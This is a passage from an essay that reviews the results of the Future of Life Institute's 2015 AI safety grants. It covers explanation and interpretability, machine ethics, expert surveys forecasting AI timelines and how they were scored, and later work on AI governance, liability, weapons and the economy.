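The researchers generated accounts of 24 routes at all 36 combinations of settings and counted the words. Detailed accounts averaged 55 to 104 words, and the most general ones 10 to 18. This shows that the settings worked, but not that anyone understood or trusted the robot more, because the test involved no listeners. The program also couldn't answer "Why are you late?", because it described the route without giving reasons for it. Selvaraj (2017) made this distinction himself in *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*,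 a master's thesis that Veloso co-supervised. "I came via Fifth Avenue" is a description, and adding "because it was the shortest path" makes it an explanation.

### Networks without a readable log

Verbalization works because people have already given every item in the robot's log a meaning, so the program only has to translate entries such as "point in corridor 3200" into English. A neural network's decision comes from millions of numbers that no one has labelled, so a program has no meanings to translate. A complete record of the network's calculations would be accurate, but almost no reader could use it.

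Selvaraj ran into this problem when he tried to avoid labelling maps by hand. He trained a network to use a photograph taken outside the elevator to recognise which of six floors the robot had reached. It identified the floor correctly in every test photograph, but the robot now relied on a component that couldn't provide explanations for its answers.

To solve this, he calculated how much a small change to each pixel would affect the network's confidence, which gives a heat map of the important parts of the picture. A second network then named the objects in those parts, and a template turned the names and positions into a sentence. The robot might say that it recognised a floor because of a chair on the far right. But the heat map shows only where the network is sensitive, not what it does with the information, and the word "chair" comes from a different network, so the sentence could sound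 convincing but give the wrong reason.

Interpretability researchers now look for the meanings that verbalization took for granted. They search for patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to recognisable concepts, and test a suspected pattern by changing it and checking whether the output changes as expected. The 2015 round paid for very little work on understanding networks. Among the project titles in the Future of Life Institute annual report, only Veloso's and Dietterich's mention explanation, and Fuxin Li's project was about predicting when a network would be wrong. Koh and Liang's influence functions were the main exception, though they trace a prediction to the training data rather than to the network's internal workings.

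The grants may have indirectly influenced DARPA's decision to start a programme on "explainable artificial intelligence". Open Philanthropy staff wrote in *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that the programme might be related to the interest and press around the 2015 competition, but that they had no specific information about a causal connection. DARPA also had good reasons of its own to want the systems it builds for soldiers to be understandable.

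Robotics researchers kept using verbalization where logs were available. Zhu, Perera and colleagues, including Veloso, extended it to a humanoid robot in *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes a system in which a language model narrates a robot's experience. Users can choose urgent alerts, a plain summary or full technical detail, much as CoBot's users could.

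A language model can also write out its reasoning step by step in English. It generates that text in the same way as any other text, so a reader can't assume that it provides what earlier networks lacked, a record of what produced the answer.

### Models that can already discuss ethics

In 2017 Conitzer and colleagues thought that a program could not work from a moral dilemma described in ordinary language, so researchers would have to translate each one into a list of features. Language models can work directly from the description. They can identify the promise or the conflict of interest in a dilemma and argue for either side, because they have learned from an enormous amount of text in which people do the same.

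The cheapest 2015 project came closest to anticipating this. According to the Future of Life Institute announcement, Kaj Sotala proposed to test whether deep learning could acquire moral concepts the way people do. The round's published results include no paper by him, so he gets credit only for the guess.

A model that can discuss ethics won't necessarily behave ethically, and its developer still has to decide which values it should act on. AI companies now write these values down. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles, then trained it on the revisions. Next, a model used the principles to choose the better of two answers, and these choices replaced human judgments about harmfulness in RLHF. OpenAI first published its own principles, the Model Spec, in 2024.

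These documents show little sign of the earlier work on machine ethics. *Constitutional AI* describes its principles as chosen in a fairly ad hoc way. When Anthropic published the principles behind its Claude models in 2023, it named sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and a set of rules from DeepMind, but none of FLI's projects. The constitution that replaced them in January 2026 relies mainly on explanation and the model's judgment, with a few absolute prohibitions. That mixture resembles Rossi's plan for basic laws and flexible priorities, but anyone writing rules for a powerful assistant might arrive at it independently.

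Conitzer's idea of combining many people's views has a closer modern counterpart from 2023, when Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles and trained an experimental model on the results. In a 2024 paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman, Russell and others argued that developers should use voting theory to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. Developers face these choices whenever their raters disagree, and the kidney study shows on a small scale how much they can matter.

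The machine ethics projects are best classed as *absorbed*. Academics still study their questions in work on AI ethics and collective decisions. Companies use written principles, but their reasons for doing so have no demonstrable link to the grants. FLI has a good claim to credit for the Duke research, since both the 2017 paper and the kidney study acknowledge its support.

Robot verbalization also counts as *absorbed*, since it became part of research on how people and robots interact. FLI lists the 2016 paper among its results, but the paper's acknowledgements mention only the US Department of Defense, so FLI probably deserves only a small share of the credit. Interpretability research, which took on the harder problem of explaining a neural network, developed largely without money from the 2015 round.

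## Forecasting when advanced AI would arrive

How urgent safety research was in 2015 depended on how soon machines would match people at most kinds of work, which few people had studied carefully. AI Impacts, a small project led by Katja Grace, received $49,310 to study it. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports that this grant and $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute were enough to pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

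### Brains and sudden jumps

AI Impacts had already begun two studies when it applied. One compared the brain with supercomputers in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links in a large network that a computer can follow each second. A brain does something similar when a signal crosses a synapse, the connection between two nerve cells. AI Impacts estimated that a brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 signals per second, for a total of 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. Sequoia, a leading supercomputer of the time, managed about 23 trillion, so the brain was between slightly slower and 28 times as fast. This suggested that hardware would not hold AI back for long, but it couldn't show when anyone would write the software.

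The other study looked for sudden jumps in past technologies, to judge whether AI might make one. It continued long after the grant, and by 2020 AI Impacts had examined more than 30 trends and found ten jumps that each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The first atomic bombs made such a jump in the energy per kilogram of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable made one in the speed of messages across the ocean. Large jumps are therefore possible but uncommon. They are probably rarer than the study suggests, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends because it suspected they contained a jump.

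### Asking the researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the project's best-known work, a survey from May and June 2016. The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views on it would be no more likely to reply than others.

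The main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave either three dates or three probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average probability that such machines would exist reached 10% in 2025, nine years after the survey, and 50% in 2061, after 45 years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an earlier survey in which the probability reached 50% between 2040 and 2050, but that survey asked only about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person.

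A smaller group was asked about jobs instead of tasks, specifically when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2138, 122 years after the survey. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close, yet they were 77 years apart. People may have confused what machines could do with what employers would adopt. The second group had also just considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

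Forecasts varied with the wording of the question. When respondents were asked for the year when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%, their median answer was 40 years away. Others were asked for the chance that it would arrive within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%. Forecasts also varied by where researchers had taken their first degree. Those who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. The North American group thought machines would need about 41 years to replace surgeons and 124 to replace AI researchers.

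No single date from such a survey deserves much trust. Changes between surveys are more informative, because AI Impacts kept the main questions the same. The repeats in 2022 and 2023 gave these combined forecasts:

| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
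| 10% chance of full automation of jobs | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of jobs | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The main forecast moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the twelve months that included the release of ChatGPT. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) contacted researchers from six publications and conferences instead of two, and 2,778 (15%) replied. The change of sample doesn't seem to explain the shift, since researchers from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's. The wording of the question still mattered as much as before. People asked to name a year put even odds 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities put them 34 years away. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, with over 1,000 researchers.

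### How the forecasts turned out

The surveys also asked about specific tasks, some of which AI has now done.

| Task | Survey | Even odds by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2016 | 2019 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in readable Python | 2016 | 2024 | Done by February 2023 |
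| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | Done in 2025 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | Done in September 2026 |
| The same | 2024 | About 2054 | Done in September 2026 |

The contest result came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in November 2025 that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) records that a Google DeepMind system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students the same year. The Millennium problems are famous questions with a prize of $1 million each. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) contrasts the 2024 survey's forecast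 with the fact that OpenAI solved one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, less than two years later.

A median forecast is only the date by which the forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not, so it can be far off without the method being worthless. Calibration is a better test, meaning that events given a 10% chance should happen about 10% of the time. As of February 2023, the 2016 survey's forecasts were fairly well calibrated. They implied that AI would have done about nine of the 32 tasks by then, and it had done about ten, although several were hard to judge.

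The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or two-thirds as long (0.29).

If the survey's forecasts were well calibrated, AI should achieve about three of the 32 tasks before the date by which forecasters gave it a 10% chance. Many more than three would suggest poor calibration. The Putnam was one of these early successes, since researchers who named years gave AI a 10% chance by 2031 and it succeeded in 2025. But the mathematical tasks largely depend on the same ability, so the survey's misses on them should count as one large mistake about mathematical reasoning rather than several independent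 pieces of bad luck.

The 2024 forecast is harder to excuse because researchers made it so close to the event. Forecasters with more practice were also surprised. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%. Todd, who had argued publicly that very advanced AI might come by 2030, had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

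Forecasts of AI coding progress have also tended to be too slow. In 2023, researchers expected AI to be able to build a payment website from scratch by 2028. No one has run that test, but the independent evaluator METR has measured the length of programming tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. The median expert on a forecasting panel surveyed in spring 2026 expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

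People forecast better when they have a recent trend to extend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people, mostly newcomers to the field who expected rapid progress, on forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best model's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems with known answers, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were slightly too optimistic about a test of software repairs (they forecast 88%, and the result was 80.9%) and too pessimistic about one in cybersecurity (62%, and the result was 82%). They also expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

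These results suggest that forecasts of next year's test scores are useful, but that predicted dates several decades away mostly reflect how optimistic researchers are at the time. The 2016 researchers could not have used any trend in test scores to predict when AI would solve a problem that no mathematician had been able to solve.

### What to fund when the date is unknown

Funders had to choose projects without knowing when advanced AI would arrive. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford received about $120,000 to build a model of this choice. He planned to combine the probability of each arrival date, the diminishing returns to extra work, and people's tendency to see nearby problems more clearly than distant ones.

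One argument in the proposal favours work that would matter if AI came soon. If AI is far off, many more people will have time to work on its safety later. If it is close, nobody else will get the chance. A simple example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving in ten years and an 80% chance of arriving in 40. By the early date, researchers will have done 10 units of work suited to that case, and by the late date 200 units suited to the other. If each doubling of the work brings the same benefit, an extra unit is worth the probability of the case divided by the work done on it:

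- early arrival: 0.2 / 10 = 0.02
- late arrival: 0.8 / 200 = 0.004

The extra unit does five times as much good in the early case, although that case is four times less likely. The argument therefore holds as long as the chance of AI coming soon isn't negligible, even for people who don't expect it soon. The 2016 survey's 10% chance by 2025 met that condition, and so did Open Philanthropy's own estimate that year.

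There are good reasons to doubt the conclusion. Early work may be wasted if nobody knows what the technology will look like, and in his proposal, Cotton-Barratt expected advanced AI to have a different design from the systems of 2015. The benefits of training researchers can also grow over time, because they go on to train others. Cotton-Barratt accepted that theory and training would be the better choice if AI were decades away. The argument is strongest against projects that take a long time to produce results and would be useless if interrupted, such as MIRI's research on ideal agents.

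### Fault trees and the limits of computation

Seth Baum, who ran a small institute that studied global catastrophes, received $100,000 to apply the methods of engineering risk analysis to superintelligence. One of these methods, the fault tree, starts with a disaster and works backwards through the events that could cause it, showing which must happen together and which would be enough alone. Suppose a disaster requires someone to build a superintelligence (50%), the machine to have unsafe goals (40% if someone builds it), and people to fail to contain it (50% if its goals are unsafe). The chance of disaster is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. A government rule that halved the chance of unsafe goals would reduce the chance of disaster to 5%.

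Baum and Anthony Barrett published a model of this kind in 2017. It is mainly useful for showing exactly where two people disagree. For example, one may doubt that anyone can build such a machine, while the other may trust people to contain it. But the method can't improve the numbers put into it, which are guesses because the technology doesn't exist yet. A tree may also leave out the way a disaster actually happens.

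Bart Selman of Cornell University received $25,000 to study how quickly AI could go from human level to far beyond it. He planned to use complexity theory, which studies how the computing needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For example, if looking one step further ahead doubles the work, a machine a million times faster can search only about 20 steps further. An "intelligence explosion" would run into diminishing returns on problems like this. The argument's weakness is that these limits usually apply to perfect solutions of the hardest cases. A machine could far outdo people without finding perfect solutions, since people don't find them either.

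According to the Future of Life Institute, Selman wrote in his proposal that there was a general consensus that AI would reach human level within one or two decades. A year later, the survey found nothing like that consensus, though Selman's dates now look more accurate than the survey's.

### Who makes the forecasts now

AI Impacts still runs its surveys, but larger organisations now do much of this forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In spring 2026 it asked when most of the panel would agree that AI could outdo nearly all professionals at non-physical work, at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

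The AI Futures Project, a small research group that models how AI speeds up the work of making better AI, expects much faster progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the group's model at first extended METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. The group came to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knew how long a task AI would have to complete before it could replace them. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

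Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions, since automating AI research is a narrower achievement than outperforming professionals in every office job. The rest comes from disagreement about whether AI progress will speed up further progress.

The surveys have shaped public discussion. TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile in its series on influential people in AI, credits Grace with giving the public some sense of what researchers expect. Decisions that depend on the forecast dates are harder to find. AI companies mostly base their safety rules on what a model can already do. OpenAI's preparedness framework, which Epoch AI used for some of its questions, rates models by the dangers they pose, regardless of the year. Governments quote forecasts, but there is no clear public case of a government basing a law on them. Funders rely on forecasts most because they have to decide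 years in advance which research will be ready in time.

Expert surveys and AI forecasting are *in use*, though people consult them as evidence more than they base binding decisions on them. Baum's approach is *absorbed* into risk analysis, and Cotton-Barratt's into research on how charities should set priorities. Selman's project has *ended*, with no clear successor. FLI deserves substantial credit for the first survey. Its grant was funding AI Impacts when the survey took place, and the paper's acknowledgments list FLI along with the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy then continued funding the project with a grant in December 2016 and a renewal of $100,000 over two years. For less than $50,000, FLI helped start the most widely quoted series of surveys in the field, which makes the grant one of the round's best bargains even though many of the predicted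 dates were wrong.

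## Research on AI policy, law and the economy

The largest grant of the 2015 round, $1.5 million, paid for research on what governments and companies should do before AI surpassed human abilities. It went to Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which set up a joint centre. Smaller grants funded research on legal liability, autonomous weapons, financial markets and jobs.

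### Planning before the technology exists

*AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the centre's proposal, which used nuclear fission as a warning. According to the proposal, policy for such technologies had often come after they were in use, which had created catastrophic risks. Safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to carry out, so researchers would have to develop and test them before anyone could build it. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), the grant would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI.

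The new Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre held two workshops. The first, in May 2016, covered technical safety and geopolitics, including whether countries could develop AGI together, as they had built the International Space Station. The second was on responsible AI development, especially international governance and surveillance. Participants looked for weaknesses in the centre's research agenda and, in a session with Open Philanthropy, suggested projects for large funders.

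The centre's early publications were *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a technical paper that drew hundreds of news articles; Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*; and a draft by the philosopher Toby Ord on what AI developers could learn from the atomic bomb project. The final version of Ord's paper came out only in 2022.

### Openness and races

Bostrom thought it was mostly good for society in the short term for AI developers to share their work, and that sharing safety methods and goals was probably good in the long term too. He was more worried about sharing source code and scientific advances, because this could narrow the gap between competitors just as AI became dangerous. For example, a company two years ahead of its nearest rival can spend a year on a safety precaution and stay ahead. If it publishes everything and its lead shrinks to a month, the same precaution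 would let the rival overtake it.

Secrecy has drawbacks too, since it concentrates power and keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. The dispute over secrecy became practical after ChatGPT's release, when some companies let anyone download their models and others kept theirs private.

The Anh Han's 2018 grant from FLI funded a study of when competitors in such a race would keep to a safety agreement. In a simplified example with invented numbers, two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If they are equally careful, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips its safety work, that company wins. Whenever the winner has skipped its safety work, there is some risk of an accident that destroys the prize. The table shows one company's average result.

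| Its choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 0 |
| Careless, 30% accident risk | 70 | 35 |
| Careless, 60% accident risk | 40 | 20 |

With a 30% risk, each company does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so both are careless and get 35 each instead of 50. Only an outside authority, or a penalty they agree on in advance, can prevent this. With a 60% risk, each company prefers to be careful as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Ord presented early work at Bostrom's centre that pointed to this more hopeful case, in which rational players have strong incentives to avoid a race.

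In 2020, Han and three colleagues published a much richer model in *To Regulate or Not*. They found that the need for regulation depends crucially on the length of the race. If someone can win quickly, those who ignore safety tend to win, and society may need to restrain them. In a longer race, society benefits from more risk-taking under some conditions, and strict rules would then do harm. Conn quotes Han as hoping that the project would lead to advice on when to regulate. The model can't give that advice by itself, because the right advice depends on the accident risk and the time left, and past AI forecasts show how poorly anyone knows the time left.

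Companies now face a similar choice in their safety policies, some of which allow a company to weaken its protections if a competitor releases a comparable model without them. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has roots in Bostrom's centre, have analysed this practice and raised concerns about it, according to its annual report (GovAI (2026)).

### From a line in a project list to an institute

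The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the most important result of the 2015 policy grants, and records from both the funder and the institute support the connection. Kumar's list of the Oxford-Cambridge centre's projects includes helping Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist, set up a research group on the global politics of AI. GovAI names that group, founded in 2016, as one of its two predecessors. The other was the Governance of AI Program, which Dafoe established at Bostrom's institute in 2017. FLI describes it as the main research programme that evolved from the Oxford-Cambridge centre.

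FLI gave Dafoe another $276,000 in 2018, and GovAI thanked FLI, Open Philanthropy and the Leverhulme Trust that year. FLI was never the main funder for long. Open Philanthropy had already supported Dafoe's work at Yale in 2017, and Good Ventures records a further $429,770 for his work at Oxford. Open Philanthropy also gave Bostrom's institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

A second institution, Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, has a weaker connection to the grant. Kumar's list also includes the work to set up this centre, which received about $15 million for ten years. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced that award in December 2015, three months after FLI's grants began, and described the new centre as a separate body that would collaborate with the FLI-funded one. The Leverhulme Centre's founders must have done most of the planning before FLI's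 money could have made much difference, but in *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI* they credited Musk's donation with "massively boosting" the field.

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) set out the research agenda he had first drafted in July 2017. His team divided the subject into three areas: what the technology might become, how companies and states would compete over it, and what kind of governance would be desirable. The team's early work included Jeffrey Ding's report on China's AI strategy, which corrected several common misconceptions about competition with the United States.

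In 2018, the team had almost no advice to offer governments yet. Jade Leung, one of its researchers, said they did not have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations" for the near term. FLI had paid for a centre to develop policies three years earlier, and a funder judging the grant in 2018 could reasonably have called it a disappointment.

### The malicious use report

The group's best-known early product was a report on a nearer danger, the misuse of AI by criminals, terrorists and governments. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) came out of a workshop that Bostrom's institute hosted on the subject in 2017, and was written by Miles Brundage of Oxford, Shahar Avin of Cambridge and 24 others. They warned that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and allow new ones, such as personalised fraud, drone swarms and automated propaganda. They advised researchers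 to consider misuse before publishing and to adopt habits from computer security, such as hiring people to attack a system before its release.

Several co-authors were soon able to act on this advice. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, which in February 2019 held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse. Both later helped to found Anthropic. Their roles make it plausible that the report had some influence, though people worried enough to write it might have acted the same way anyway.

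FLI probably contributed to the report indirectly. Its grant to the joint centre was running at the time, and the report's lead authors came from the two partner institutes. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk records that Avin engaged extensively with others about the report.

GovAI now tries to quantify such dangers. In a December 2025 report, Luca Righetti estimated that if AI helped another 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. He expected this to cause an average of 12,000 more deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reached similar middle estimates, but all were highly uncertain. Protective measures could lower the risk considerably.

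### Into governments and companies

GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and has grown quickly since. It ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff and spent $11.9 million that year, nearly eight times FLI's entire grant for the original centre. About 60% of the people who complete its three-month fellowships have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later. Some of its former researchers and current staff have helped to write specific rules or run public institutions:

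- **The European Union's code of practice.** Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair in the drafting of the code for the most capable general-purpose models. It tells companies how they can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act.
- **The UK AI Security Institute.** By November 2025 Leung was its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The institute tests leading companies' models for dangerous abilities.
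- **Google DeepMind's safety framework.** Dafoe moved to DeepMind, where in May 2024 he was one of three authors who introduced the company's Frontier Safety Framework. It describes abilities that would require extra protections, such as being able to help with serious cyberattacks.

GovAI also reports that its work informed the first international scientific report on the risks of AI. Of these examples, the European code is the best evidence that research shaped a rule. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, had recommended that developers of the most capable models assess risks before release, allow outside scrutiny and keep monitoring models afterwards. The code, which Anderljung helped to draft, contains versions of all three recommendations.

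### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

The institute that had received the grant closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, blames the closure on the administration of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The institute had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring, so it gradually lost its lead researchers and many of its younger ones, and much of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million went unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

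Sandberg worked at the institute for many years and warns that his account is not impartial. In one of his examples, staff had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. They jokingly called that amount of work a unit, "the Oxford".

The closure did little damage to AI governance research, because GovAI had already left to escape the same restrictions. Open Philanthropy also continued to fund work at the university. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) lists $5.4 million over four years for a programme on technical questions in AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. The episode shows funders that a prestigious host can provide credibility and recruits at first, then become an obstacle once a group needs to grow quickly.

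### What $55 million bought in Washington

Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University was almost 37 times as large as FLI's grant to the Oxford-Cambridge centre, and it paid for a different kind of research. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. His staff translated Chinese documents and collected data on computer chips, patents and researchers to answer questions that American officials already had.

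Chip export controls are the clearest case of possible influence. Saif Khan and other CSET analysts recommended that the United States and its allies limit China's access to the machines that make advanced chips. Khan later joined the White House National Security Council staff. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

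Even here, the government might have acted without CSET. American officials were already pressing the Netherlands to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China before CSET opened. CSET's research probably affected the details of the export controls more than the decision to impose them. It's hard to say whether the controls made AI safer. They may have given American companies a longer lead, which they could use to work on safety if Bostrom's argument is right, or they may have made both countries more determined to win.

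CSET's researchers influenced policy sooner than Bostrom's centre did because they had far more money and a specific audience. They also started four years later, when officials were more interested. In 2015 hardly anyone in government was asking what to do about advanced AI.

### Who answers for what a machine does?

The smaller grants from 2015 mostly concerned problems that existing laws and institutions would have to solve. Peter Asaro of The New School in New York received $116,974 to study who should pay when an autonomous system does harm. He presented the issue in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2016). For example, a shopping program might buy something illegal that neither its owner nor its developer could have predicted. Courts often ask whether someone should have foreseen the harm, and in this case perhaps nobody could have. The program isn't a legal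 person, so a court can't hold it responsible either. Making the developer pay regardless of fault would compensate victims but might discourage useful products.

Asaro had promised a book with policy recommendations. FLI's published selection of results, which mostly covers the first year or so, includes only the paper and several talks from his project. FLI itself later took up the subject in its *FLI Position Paper on AI Liability* (2022).

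The law is still unsettled. The European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. A revised EU directive on defective products treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It will help people who suffer injury or property damage, but many of the harms AI agents cause will be of other kinds. GovAI researchers have proposed technical systems that would tie each agent to an identifiable user, since a court can't hold anyone liable if nobody knows whose agent caused the harm.

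Heather Roff received about $137,000 to study how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control", according to the 2015 news report *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Campaigners had coined the phrase, and diplomats liked it partly because it was vague. In a 2016 briefing for United Nations delegates, Roff and Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 tried to define it. They argued that people who press a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, are not in control. They said control requires predictable technology, accurate information, enough time to intervene and someone who is accountable for the result. FLI's selection of results lists nothing by Roff, so the evidence that its grant paid for the briefing is weak.

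In its annual report for 2018, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that the UN effort to limit autonomous weapons had "collapsed". That was premature, because states agreed on guiding principles the next year, including one that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The talks have continued since, but no treaty banning autonomous weapons is in force. FLI also persuaded leading AI companies and researchers to make an unenforceable pledge not to build them.

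Wendell Wallach's $180,000 grant paid for three workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State. He wanted to bring together engineers, lawyers and ethicists who were working on the same problems without knowing about one another. The Future of Life Institute records that 25 people attended the first meeting in April 2016, including representatives of the US Navy's research office and the World Economic Forum. Wallach and Gary Marchant, another of the organisers, later argued for an international body to coordinate the governance of AI. In 2025 the UN created a scientific panel and a regular international meeting on the subject, but by then many others had been calling for such bodies.

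### Markets and jobs

Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan studied financial trading, where machines already made many decisions. Programs traded shares faster than people could react, and nobody understood well how this affected market stability. Wellman proposed to simulate markets full of trading programs and use game theory to select the strategies they would adopt when competing with one another. He could then look for conditions in which one program could exploit the rest or a sudden fall in prices could spread to banks. In a 2016 workshop paper, he and Uday Rajan also argued that more capable programs would take more initiative, so regulators needed to clarify which kinds of trading were unacceptable.

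The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, warned in 2024 that banks and traders using similar AI models might all buy or sell at once. Wellman's method is suited to studying this danger, but the board had many other sources of concern.

David Parkes of Harvard studied economies in which many AI systems deal with one another. He planned to use mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules so that selfish participants produce a good outcome. In one well-known auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders gain nothing by misstating what the item is worth to them. The question was largely theoretical in 2015, but AI agents can now shop and negotiate for their users. GovAI's research on cooperation between AI systems led to the creation of a $15 million foundation on the subject.

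Michael Webb, an economist, received about $76,000 to study taxes in an economy that was gradually automating all its work. Suppose 100 adults live in a country where each worker earns $100,000 and each unemployed person receives $20,000 from taxes on those wages. The tax rate is about 2% if 10 people are unemployed, 20% if 50 are, and 80% if 80 are. At 80%, people who still had jobs might see little reason to work, including those whose work was needed for further progress. Webb wanted to find how taxes and subsidies should change over time to avoid this problem. One option is to tax the owners of the machines, though that could also slow investment.

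FLI's selection includes no publication from the project. Webb became better known for later research that compared the text of patents with job descriptions to predict which occupations AI would affect. GovAI researchers have since estimated that, at the average US company, language models could directly help with 17% of the workforce's tasks, or 47% once companies partly build the models into their other software. In a controlled trial of legal work, AI raised productivity by 34 to 140% on most of the tasks tested. Such studies measure how AI can affect tasks, which isn't enough to establish how many workers will lose their jobs. No country yet has the mass unemployment that Webb's problem assumes.

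Moshe Vardi of Rice University received $69,000 for a one-day summit on AI and work, planned for Washington in spring 2017. He hoped to put the subject on the national agenda without the usual alarmism. It is now on the agenda, though there is no sign that the summit contributed to this. The US government's AI plan instructs the Department of Labor to measure AI's effects on employment, and GovAI has advised on how to do so.

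### The problem of credit

Tracing a policy to a grant is harder than tracing a scientific paper to one, because laws don't credit the work they draw on. Officials take ideas from many places, often without remembering where, and policy institutes have an incentive to claim as much influence as they can. GovAI's statements that others drew on its work, for example, are probably true but provide little evidence about what would have happened without that work.

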